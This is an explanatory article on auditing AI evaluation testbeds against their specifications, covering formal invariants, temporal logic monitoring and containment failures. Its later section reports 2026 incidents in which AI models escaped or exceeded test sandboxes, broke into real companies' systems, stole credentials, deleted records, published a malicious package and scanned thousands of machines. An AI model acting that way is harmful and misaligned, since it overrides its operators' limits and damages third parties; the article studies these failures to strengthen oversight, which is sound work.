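# Auditing experimental AI systems against written constraints: how reviewers check that a testbed meets its specification

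## Testbeds, specifications and audits

An AI testbed is the complete set-up in which researchers run an AI system to measure what it can do, test whether it is safe, or train it. It includes the model, the tools the model can use, the environment it acts in, the scorer that decides whether it succeeded, and the logging that records what happened. A testbed's specification is the written list of constraints it must satisfy, such as "no internet access" or "the model cannot read the answers". An audit is an independent check, against evidence, of whether those constraints held.

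There are few agreed methods for such checks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that NIST, the US standards institute, ran until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes sandbox configuration from its scope and refers readers to other documents for it. The clearest definitions come from older fields, chiefly quality management and aerospace engineering.

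### The parts of a testbed

To evaluate a chatbot, an evaluator gives it a prompt and scores the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with evaluating an agent, a language model that works in a loop. The agent calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and decides on its next call. Its work takes many steps and changes files or databases along the way, so the evaluator has to provide an environment that it can change.

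The model runs inside a scaffold, the program that sends the model's tool calls to the environment and returns the results. The environment contains whatever the agent works on, such as flights, hotels and bookings in a travel simulation. In *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, the environment also holds the correct answers, which are hidden from the model. The framework also has a separate runner that coordinates the other parts and logs their actions without evaluating them.

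A run is one execution from start state to score. Its transcript records the model's messages, its stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The scorer may read the transcript, but often it inspects the environment's final state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company's engineers, explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight when the database contains no reservation.

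*FDE-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents configure the environments that software runs in. The agent can use a command line, write files, read files and submit its work. It works in a container, an isolated software environment, on an internal network. Its outgoing traffic passes through a logged proxy that lets it reach package registries, the public stores of ready-made software. When the agent submits, the harness (the program that manages the run) collects only the files that the task declares as gradable and tears down the live environment. It then applies those files to a clean copy in a fresh sandbox and runs a hidden set of checks, so none of the agent's other changes to the live environment remain during scoring. The scorer's own builds, however, have unrestricted internet access, so the statement "the testbed has restricted internet access" would be true of the agent's container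 but not of those builds.

A score depends on all of these parts, not just the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results, until a researcher at Anthropic found faults in the grading and the tasks. After the team fixed them and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the scaffold as part of what an evaluation tests. Some testbeds have more parts that can go wrong. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses a simulated user to talk to the agent, so it also needs a check on whether that user behaved coherently.

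Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, write the whole apparatus as a list of eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

U is the system under test, E is the environment, and B is the boundary around them. C is the range of inputs and disturbances the experimenter can vary. M stands for the monitors, I for the means of intervening (such as a cut-off switch), and A for the evidence the experimenter preserves. R is the residual risk, which the controls don't cover. The boundary and the residual risk are easy to omit from a parts list because nobody installs them as components, but most of the constraints in a specification concern the boundary. Terms vary between authors. Singh and colleagues call the whole apparatus a sandbox and use "testbed" only for the configured infrastructure.

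### What testbeds are for

The most familiar use of a testbed is to measure capability, or how often an agent completes a kind of task. Safety testing uses similar equipment to find out whether an agent does something harmful when it has the opportunity, or whether a safeguard stops it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the testbed's tasks many times, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

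A sandbox suits all of these uses because an agent can fail in it without irreversible harm, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out. However, a fair comparison needs every agent to face the same task under the same conditions, whereas a training environment may raise the difficulty as the agent improves. Defects also have different effects. If a scorer accepts a false repair during a capability test, the evaluator publishes a wrong number, but if it does so during training, the model learns to produce false repairs and keeps producing them outside the testbed.

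### An example with six constraints

In a hypothetical testbed, an agent attempts 100 software repair tasks. For each task, it receives a faulty program, a description of the fault and a command line inside a sandbox. When the agent submits a repair, the scorer runs tests that the agent has not seen. The evaluator reports the share of tasks on which every test passes. The testbed's specification contains six constraints.

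1. The sandbox has no network connection except to the model's API, the interface through which it exchanges text with the model on the provider's servers. With an open connection the agent could download a published repair or attack other people's computers, as OpenAI models reportedly did in 2026 when they left their test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform, an incident that PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions.
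2. The agent cannot read the scorer or the reference answers. If it can, a high score may reflect copying and not repair.
3. Every run starts from the same clean state. Files left over from an earlier run can give away a solution or cause a failure that has nothing to do with the agent.
4. No run uses more than 200,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. An agent that exceeds the limit has had more room to work than the agents with which readers will compare it.
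5. The model is the version that the report names. Otherwise readers credit one model with another model's score.
6. The model does not recognise that it is under test. A model that does may behave better, or worse, than it would in ordinary use.

Builders of real testbeds already impose several of these constraints. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark with tasks from students, withholds the scoring rubric from the agent throughout the run. It also takes a snapshot of the file system before and after the run, so that the scorer receives only files the agent created or modified. The third constraint addresses a problem Anthropic encountered in its internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by previous trials. *MM-ToolSandBox* has a limit like the fourth, but in steps instead of tokens. It allows 100 interaction steps and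 also sets a time limit for each scenario.

### Conformance and validity

The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary standard for quality management, defines a specification as a document stating requirements. ERA's *Specification*, an entry in the glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces that wording. (A new edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), replaced the 2015 text in May 2026 and modified some definitions.) The International Atomic Energy Agency defines conformity as "fulfilment of a requirement". For a testbed, conformance means that the testbed matches its specification both as its operators built it and as they ran it. A firewall may match the specification on the day of installation and stop matching it a week later, when an engineer opens a port to fix something else.

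A testbed can meet its specification even if the specification is poor. NASA's systems engineering guidance distinguishes verification from validation. Verification shows whether "the product was done right", with objective evidence for every "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation shows whether "the right product was done", by checking that the system does what its users need where they will use it. NASA warns that systems sometimes pass verification but fail validation. Reviewers verify a testbed by checking whether the operators built and ran what the specification describes, and assess its validity by checking whether the specification describes the right thing. These terms are not yet settled in AI, and NIST has asked for public input on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

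*CORE-Bench* provides a real example of the gap. One fault in its grading was that the scorer marked "96.12" as wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". A scorer that correctly applies an exact-match rule conforms to its specification, but it does not measure whether the agent reproduced the result. In the repair example, all six constraints could hold even if 40 of the 100 faults came from public projects whose repairs were in the model's training data. The score would then overstate the agent's skill, and an auditor who checked the six constraints would miss the problem because none of them covers training data.

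A testbed can also violate its specification with little effect on the result. Suppose one run used 203,000 tokens. This is a nonconformity, but a single run can change the overall score by at most one percentage point. It is sensible to record a deviation, with its reason and its effect on the result. Quality managers similarly use concessions, which the IAEA defines as permission to use or release a nonconforming product, generally within stated limits.

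A methodological reviewer, who judges whether a design can support its intended conclusion, can do much of this work before the first run. According to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for testers at the US Department of Defense, a test must identify the system's intended tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that allow inferences across the conditions. In the repair example, the hidden tests define the outcome and the 100 tasks are the test points. A reviewer would ask whether those tasks cover the programming languages and program sizes that the conclusion is about.

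Singh and colleagues also separate claims about the sandbox from claims about deployment. An experiment shows that the system has some property inside the sandbox, in the scenarios that the experimenters ran, such as "the agent repaired 61 of the 100 faults." Users of the result usually want a claim about deployment, such as "the agent can maintain our company's code." The testbed's conformance to its specification supports the first claim. Inferring the second requires assumptions, including that the sandbox resembles the real setting closely enough and that the tasks cover what happens there. Each assumption needs its own evidence.

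### Audit and evaluation

ISO 9000:2015, as reproduced in ERA's *Audit*, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the object fulfils the audit criteria. *Audit* (2013), in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, refers to "specified requirements" instead of criteria. Under either definition, an auditor needs something written down to audit against. Independent auditors are not responsible for what they examine, but they may belong to the same organisation (a first-party audit), act for a customer or another interested party (second-party), or come from an independent outside body (third-party).

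An evaluation measures a model and produces a score, while an audit checks the testbed and produces a finding on each constraint. For example, "the agent repaired 61 of 100 programs" is an evaluation result, and "three of the 100 runs started with files from an earlier run" is an audit finding. A high score doesn't show that a testbed meets its specification, since the testbed may leak the answers, and a low score may only reflect a weak model. The word "audit" also appears in the names of tools that examine models, such as *AgentAudit*, a framework for evaluating agents. Anthropic uses the word for a check of the testbed when it reports on an audit of *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line work. A task in that benchmark could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scorer's tests assumed a particular location, so an agent could follow the instructions and still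 fail.

Before auditors can check the six constraints, they have to restate each one as an invariant, a condition exact enough to test. Some are much easier to check than others. To check the token limit, an auditor compares 100 totals with 200,000. To check the network constraint, an auditor can try to open a forbidden connection, and *FDE-Bench* uses live probes to check its isolation. The model's version is harder to establish when the model runs on its provider's servers, because the auditor sees only the name that the API returns, not the model behind it. The sixth constraint concerns the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues propose that experimenters list, among the assumptions behind a claim, any latent state that the monitors cannot recover. If a model recognises the test without saying so, that recognition is such a state, and the sandbox logs will contain no trace of it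 unless it changes what the model does.

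## Turning a written constraint into a condition that can be checked

An auditor cannot check the sentence "the sandbox is isolated" against a record. One reviewer may think it rules out web browsing and another that it rules out all traffic, so they can read the same firewall log and reach opposite findings. Whoever wrote the constraint has to restate it as an invariant that must hold throughout a run or across all runs. This means naming the variables, specifying which parts of the testbed and what period the condition covers, stating the condition, choosing the record that will show whether it holds, and defining a breach.

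### The network constraint, step by step

Constraint 1 in the repair example allows the sandbox no network connection except to the model's API. The variables are the outbound connections, their destinations, and a list A of the API's addresses. "Outbound connection" needs a definition too. Before a program contacts a website, it usually asks a name server to translate the site's name into a numeric address, and that query can carry data out of the sandbox. If any data leaving the sandbox counts as an outbound connection, name queries violate the constraint, so the operators have to store the API's numeric address in the sandbox beforehand.

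The condition covers the agent's sandbox but not the scorer's machine, which may need different access, as it does in *FDE-Bench*. It applies from the creation of the sandbox to its deletion. If it applied only until the agent submitted its repair, a background program that the agent had started could send data out while the scorer worked. In words, the invariant is:

*At every moment from the creation of the sandbox to its deletion, every outbound connection goes to an address on list A.*

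The best record of the sandbox's network traffic is the log of the gateway, a machine outside the sandbox that all the traffic passes through. An agent with a command line might alter a log kept inside the sandbox. The transcript isn't enough because it shows the commands the agent typed but not all the traffic from the programs those commands started.

A breach occurs when the gateway forwards data to an address that is not on the list. If the gateway blocks the attempt, the condition still holds, though the operators may want to report the attempt as evidence about the agent's behavior. If ten minutes of the log are missing, the auditor can't report whether a breach occurred during that time.

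Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such conditions. It starts from propositions, which are true or false at each step of a run, and joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). It then adds operators for time, including □ (always), ◇ (eventually) and ○ (at the next step). Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write "always stop at red lights" as □(red_light → stop). The network invariant has the same form:

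□(out → api)

Here "out" means that data leaves the sandbox at this step, and "api" means that its destination is on list A. If several connections can open in one step, the condition has to cover each connection c:

□ ∀c (out(c) → destination(c) ∈ A)

First-order logic can express statements about every object of a kind. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write procedural rules for tool-using agents in a language derived from first-order LTL. Their framework computes a compliance score from the agent's trace without using a language model as a judge.

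An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a log with no outbound connections satisfies the formula, even if the log is empty because the gateway's logging was switched off. In the repair example, every exchange with the model crosses the gateway, so an empty log from a completed run shows that the logging failed. A sensible additional condition is that every model call in the transcript has a matching entry in the gateway log.

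### Safety and liveness

The network invariant is a safety property, a term from the theory of programs that is unrelated to whether an AI system is dangerous. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe a safety property as one that prohibits some "bad thing", and a liveness property as one that requires some "good thing" to happen eventually.

They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and let a run that stops repeat its last state forever. If σᵢ stands for the first i states of the run, a property P is a safety property when every run that violates it has a point of no return:

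σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

If the gateway forwards data to a forbidden address at step 412, the log up to that step proves that the system violated the invariant, and no later event can change that.

For a liveness property, no finite part of a run is ever beyond repair:

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

The constraint "Every run ends with a score" can be written as ◇score, which means that a score eventually appears. If an auditor receives a log that breaks off after nine hours without a score, they can't report a breach, because the score may have arrived in the tenth hour.

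The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "Every run has a score within two hours of its start" is a safety property, because a log that reaches two hours without a score shows a violation. A short deadline can also reduce validity by cutting off slow agents that would have succeeded.

Many conditions combine both kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agent stays within its token limit until the scorer returns a score" forbids going over the limit before the score arrives and also requires a score to arrive. The author should separate the two parts before an audit and give the second one a deadline.

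An auditor can use a partial log to show that a run violated a safety property, but needs a complete log to confirm that the run satisfied it. No log covers future runs. The standard proof for those is an invariance argument, which shows that the condition holds in the start state and that no step the system can take will break it. For the network constraint, the argument would be that the gateway's rules initially admit only the addresses on list A and that nothing inside the sandbox can change those rules or send data around the gateway.

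### Conditions that compare runs

Some constraints concern the relation between runs, so an auditor cannot check them from a single log. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is an ordinary property, which an auditor can check one run at a time. A requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

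As with liveness, no finite set of observations can refute that second condition, because further fast runs could always bring the mean down. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the set of runs in advance, since the mean over 100 specified runs can be calculated once they are complete.

Constraint 3 requires every run to start from the same clean state. Ordinary LTL can refer to only one run at a time, so Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which can refer to several. With π and π′ standing for any two runs, the "same state" part of the constraint becomes, in slightly simplified notation:

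∀π ∀π′ (start_π = start_π′)

If every run must start in the same state, two logs with different start states are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of condition 2-safety, or k-safety in the general case, where a violation never involves more than k runs. They also proved that a k-safety condition on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety condition on k copies of it running side by side. An auditor can therefore check each pair of logs as though it were a single run.

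The operators inspect a reference state of the sandbox and compute its hash, a short fingerprint of the files. The auditor then compares each run's starting hash with the reference hash. For 100 runs, this takes 100 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of runs would take 4,950. Using an inspected reference also checks that the runs started clean. If all 100 runs started with the same leftover solution, every pair would match, but no run would match the reference.

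"No run affects a later one" is a stronger condition, since an earlier run may leave traces outside the hashed files, for instance in a shared store of downloaded packages. The closest model is noninterference, a security policy that Clarkson and Schneider take from Goguen and Meseguer. It requires that deleting the commands of users with secret clearance not change anything that users with low clearance observe. In a testbed, the earlier run takes the place of the secret user. The auditor runs task B after task A, runs it again without task A, and compares what the environment returned each time. A language model rarely behaves identically twice, so it is better to replace it with a fixed script of commands for this comparison.

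### "Did not" and "could not"

Constraint 2 requires that the agent be unable to read the scorer or the reference answers. A complete file-access log can show that the agent did not read them (□¬read in LTL), but not that it was unable to, because an agent that had access and never tried leaves the same log as one that had no access.

"Did not" covers only the recorded runs, while "could not" covers every run the testbed could produce. 100 clean logs are only 100 examples of those possible runs, but a single successful read refutes both claims.

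A claim that the agent could not read the answers has to be supported by how the operators built the testbed. An auditor can check the file permissions and run a negative test by trying to open the answers from the agent's account, passing the testbed only if the attempt fails. A failed attempt rules out only the route the auditor tried. The evidence is stronger if the operators keep the answers out of the sandbox and send them to the scorer's machine after the agent has submitted its work.

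Even then, information about the answers may reach the agent in some other form, such as an error message that quotes the expected output. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. If it outputs 1, an observer can't tell from that output whether the secret has leaked. Reviewers can check a testbed by running the same script twice with different reference answers and comparing everything the environment returns before submission. If the operators changed nothing else and the environment is otherwise repeatable, a difference means that the answers have leaked.

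A leak may also build up gradually. In another of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares that together reconstruct it. A run that outputs one share does not reveal the secret, but k runs together may. The same could happen in reinforcement learning if each failed attempt revealed one hidden test, since the model carries what it learns from one attempt to the next.

How much an evaluator needs to prove depends on the conclusion. To conclude that reading the answers did not inflate the score of the 100 recorded runs, it is enough to show that the model did not read them during those runs. To use the testbed for another model next month, the evaluator needs to show that a model cannot read them. For the network constraint, the evaluator needs to show before the first run that the model cannot violate it, because the constraint also protects other people's computers and finding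 an attack in the log afterwards doesn't undo it.

### The six constraints classified

| Constraint | Condition to check | Kind | What refutes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Network | □(out → api), from creation of the sandbox to deletion | Safety, single run | One forwarded connection to an address not on list A | "Did not": a complete gateway log. "Could not": gateway rules and negative tests |
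| 2. Scorer and answers | □¬read, for every run the testbed could produce | Safety, single run; leaks by other routes require a comparison of runs | One successful read, or a response that changes with the answers | "Did not": a complete file-access log. "Could not": permissions, location of the files and negative tests |
| 3. Clean start | Starting hash = reference hash | Safety, single run; without a reference, 2-safety | One mismatch | A hash from every run and an inspection of the reference state |
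| 4. Token limit | □(tokens ≤ 200,000) | Safety, single run | One running total above the limit | Token counts for every model call |
| 5. Model version | □(version = named version) | Safety, single run | One response from another version | The provider's records; the name that the API returns is weaker evidence |
| 6. No recognition of the test | □¬recognises | Safety in form, but about internal state | A statement by the model that it is under test is strong evidence against it | No ordinary log can establish it |

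None of the six constraints is a liveness condition, which is a requirement that something eventually happens. The specification would benefit from a seventh, requiring every run to receive a score within a stated time. Without it, an operator could leave out the runs that never finished and report the success rate of the rest.

The token limit needs a definition of how tokens are counted, even though it looks like the easiest constraint to check. An agent usually resends its earlier messages to the model with each call. If it makes 50 calls that each include the same 10,000 tokens of earlier material, those tokens add 500,000 to the total when every transmission counts, or 10,000 when each token counts only once. The run breaches the limit under the first definition but may be well within it under the second.

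In Alpern and Schneider's terms, Constraint 6 has the logical form of a safety property, because one moment of recognition would violate it and nothing afterwards could undo the violation. However, that moment would occur in the model's internal state, which an ordinary log does not record.

### Checking temporal conditions automatically

Once a constraint is written as a formula, a program can check it. Alamdari and colleagues developed a method called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) for black-box systems, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. A labeller marks which propositions are true at each step. A second component then updates the formula to leave only what the rest of the run must satisfy, which is called progression.

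The formula □(submit → ◇score) requires every submission to receive a score eventually. It stays the same until the agent submits something. When the agent submits and no score has arrived, the remaining requirement becomes ◇score ∧ □(submit → ◇score). When the score arrives, ◇score is removed. A forbidden connection reduces □(out → api) to False, and TRAC reports a violation and the steps that led to it.

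The verdict on a condition can be satisfied, violated, or undecided. A condition such as □(out → api) stays undecided throughout a run without violations, because the next step could always violate it. The auditor can confirm that it was satisfied only with evidence that the sandbox no longer exists. The basic version of TRAC stops at the first violation, so Alamdari and colleagues added a version that resets the formula and continues, which lets an auditor count violations.

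They proved that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labels are perfect. To test it with imperfect labels, they collected logs from language-model agents in three simulated environments. In a delivery problem with 20 packages, agents had to follow 27 rules, including several about the order of deliveries. A cooking game had four rules and a science laboratory had five, one of which was to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

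The researchers compared TRAC, using a language model as the labeller, with language models that judged the whole log against the rules in English. They measured F1, which combines the share of a method's findings that are correct with the share of true findings that it reports. Over 40 runs for each method, TRAC had the highest scores in all three environments. Even with a small labelling model, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges.

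The labellers were right 77–79% of the time in the delivery problem, 87–99% in the cooking game and 98–99% in the laboratory. Giving the judges perfect labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble tracking events over time, not just recognising them.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues produced the answer key by running TRAC with perfect labels. If a formula misstated a rule, the answer key contained the same error, and a judge that understood the English rule correctly would have been marked wrong.

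A second experiment used artificial logs of random animals, shapes and colours to avoid the problem of recognising events. Models had to decide whether a log satisfied a rule such as "A happens, and B happens at some later point". As the gap between A and B grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, the accuracy of smaller models began to fall at a gap of about 10 and dropped almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule but became less accurate on a more complex one with 16 branches. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 had a similar effect. More precise wording did not reliably help, even with the formula attached. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a progression program does not become less accurate as the log gets longer.

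An ordinary program can label most of the propositions in the repair example by, for instance, comparing an address with a list or adding up tokens. Language models are useful for propositions that depend on the meaning of a message, such as "the agent claims to have run the tests".

TRAC can also intervene during a run. One version samples possible continuations to predict violations up to three steps ahead, then has the agent try again, reminds it of the rule, or substitutes the output of a more cautious model. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations. But an evaluator who turns on these interventions has changed the testbed, so the resulting score measures the agent and the monitor together.

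### Whether the formula keeps the author's meaning

A precise formula can still miss what its author wanted. Suppose the model's provider offers a web search that runs on its own servers. The agent requests a search through the API, and the published repair comes back from an address on list A. The condition □(out → api) holds throughout, yet the agent has done what constraint 1 was meant to prevent. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this risk as the "Formalism Trap", a term from earlier work for formal representations that fail to capture the full complexity of a social concept.

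A reviewer might catch such a gap by reading the formula, but people are not good at this. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested 55 adults on formulas in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to LTL. Each formula restricted how a robot could move in a simple game. The robot won if it reached a target within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent, and participants had to decide whether every path the formula allowed would win. They averaged 65% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

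Some participants had to construct example paths before answering, and some of those also learned whether their paths obeyed the formula. These groups spent about twice as long on the task as the control group. They scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it, against 62% for the control group, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the group without feedback, 34% of the example paths broke the formula they were meant to illustrate.

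Most participants came from a general volunteer pool and had a single session, so trained reviewers might do better, though expertise may not help much. Hurley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which accuracy was below 50% and experts in formal methods were much more confident than novices but only marginally more accurate.

These results are a good reason not to let a reviewer approve a specification by reading formulas alone, because participants had to imagine every path that a formula permitted, a task similar to a methodological reviewer's. They are a weaker objection to using formulas in an audit, where the auditor can use a program to check a log against an approved formula. The network formula is also much shorter than the study's formulas, which had between 43 and 97 symbols. That may make it easier to understand, but Hurley and colleagues found no significant link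 between length and accuracy within that range.

Keeping the constraint in English doesn't solve the problem either. Hurley and colleagues cite experiments in which people reading natural-language specifications relied on everyday habits of interpretation when they needed logic. The word "isolated" remains ambiguous, and reviewers may notice this only after the runs, when they already know which reading favours the result.

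Some organisations translate written procedures into formal conditions. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a system, in use in Nashville, that turns guidelines for emergency call-takers into signal temporal logic and checks calls against them, using language models to interpret the conversations. Software can also do some of this translation. Amazon's *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* reports more than 99% soundness, the company's own figure, for a system that checks statements against policy documents. Such a system can't supply a requirement that is missing from the document.

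The most promising remedy is to have reviewers judge examples. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people edge cases, where behaviour satisfies the formula but may violate the intent, though they have not tested this. For constraint 1, the author could prepare four short logs: a web search through the API, a name query to an outside server, a blocked connection attempt, and a connection to a listed address that also hosts an unrelated website. The reviewer decides whether each log should pass, and the author compares those decisions with the formula's results.

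The web search would satisfy the formula even though a reviewer would reject it. The author could then add the condition that no API request enables a search tool, which an auditor can check in the log of API requests. The original sentence should stay in the specification next to the formula. If an auditor later finds a run that satisfies the formula but plainly violates the sentence, the auditor can then identify a fault in the specification, even though the operators ran the testbed exactly as the formula required.

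## Four ways a testbed departs from what was intended

A conformance check misses any fault in the specification itself. Let B be the set of runs that the testbed, as built, could produce, P the set that the specification permits, and G the set that the experimenters would find acceptable. In a conformance review, reviewers check whether B ⊆ P, meaning that the specification permits every run the testbed could produce. Reviewing the specification means checking whether P ⊆ G. If both are true, the testbed can't produce a run that the experimenters would reject.

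This can go wrong in four ways, shown here with the network constraint from the repair example.

1. The environment does not match the specification. The specification requires a gateway rule that blocks outside addresses, and an engineer forgets to install it.
2. The environment matches the design, but the design rests on a false assumption. The engineer installs the rule, but the gateway's software has a flaw that lets traffic past it.
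3. The specification permits something it should have forbidden. The author allows open internet access so that the agent can download tools, and the agent uses it to attack a stranger's computer.
4. The specification contains the right constraint but sets it too loosely. The list of permitted addresses includes a site that also hosts the answers.

A real case of each type of departure came to light within three weeks in July and August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating them as repeats of one escape, and cites a law firm's advice that confusing them could lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy.

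### An environment that does not match its specification

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks in which AI developers measure how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but machines in Irregular's environment had a live connection. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations.

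Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic disclosed a seventh run, from January, which its first search had missed. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the harm in the January case and names Irregular as the builder of all four evaluations.

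| Model | Runs | How it came to attack a real system | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally disabled its target, tried eight times to exit the task, and then looked for another way to finish | Administrator access to a third party's machine, stolen credentials, and one person's personal information viewed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's domain | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records |
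| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the simulation mentioned a software package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious one under that name | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | A break-in at one company's application, which the model abandoned when it concluded that the target was real |

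The scenario with the matching name tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website, but that this domain was not widely known and the check missed it. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and then found the real company on the internet.

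Other developers had also used Irregular's environment. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during exercises that were supposed to be offline. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed that incident to the same problem with the environment. Meta has not confirmed a report in The Information that the model also altered the unnamed company's internal systems.

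Irregular and Anthropic describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular says that it "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's account fits the Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's case, where a matching name led the model to a real website. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 published a package on a public registry or why the research model scanned thousands of machines. All of these incidents required an open connection, so renaming the fictional company would have protected only one target.

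Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that AI companies that use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire", because prosecutors may have to bring charges. Most of the technical detail comes from companies with a stake in how the public interprets it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all report both the unintended connection and the matching name, and Irregular's admission reflects badly on its own work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

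A conformance review could have caught the open connection before the first run if the reviewer had tried to reach an outside website from every machine in the environment, including those the agent was supposed to attack. A review that only compared documents would have missed the fault, because the prompt correctly repeated the intended constraint.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's original count of six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At Anthropic's rate, a reviewer reading 100 random transcripts would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding a break-in. These figures also count attacks, but an open connection violates a "could not" constraint even if no agent uses it.

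The auditor would also need to establish what the specification was. Anthropic blames both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also argues that realistic exercises sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If two companies have no shared record of whether an exercise is offline, each can check it against its own understanding and find nothing wrong. Irregular now plans to document the set-up, assumptions and parameters of every challenge with its customers.

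Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the environments had met the network constraint and been offline as intended. But the review would not have found every weakness in the design. None of the four prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The specification would also have needed a separate constraint on fictional names, checked before each run because anyone can register a matching domain after an earlier check.

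A mismatch can also spoil a measurement without breaching containment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI intended the models to break into the network's external machines before reaching its protected services. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and skip that step. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from OpenAI, solved the exercise in every completed run, but it was easier than AISI intended. A test for internet access would not have revealed the fault, because the broken boundary lay inside the network. AISI published the fault with its results, so readers can treat it as a deviation from the intended design.

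### A design that rests on a false assumption

ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI's test environment gave its models no direct internet access, but in July 2026 the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the environment's software, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The design relied on the assumption that this software would contain the models.

Whether such a testbed conforms depends on what its specification describes. In the repair example, the author could write the network constraint in either of these ways:

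*Configuration: The sandbox's only network route runs through the gateway, and the gateway's rules admit only the addresses on list A.*

*Property: No data can leave the sandbox except to an address on list A.*

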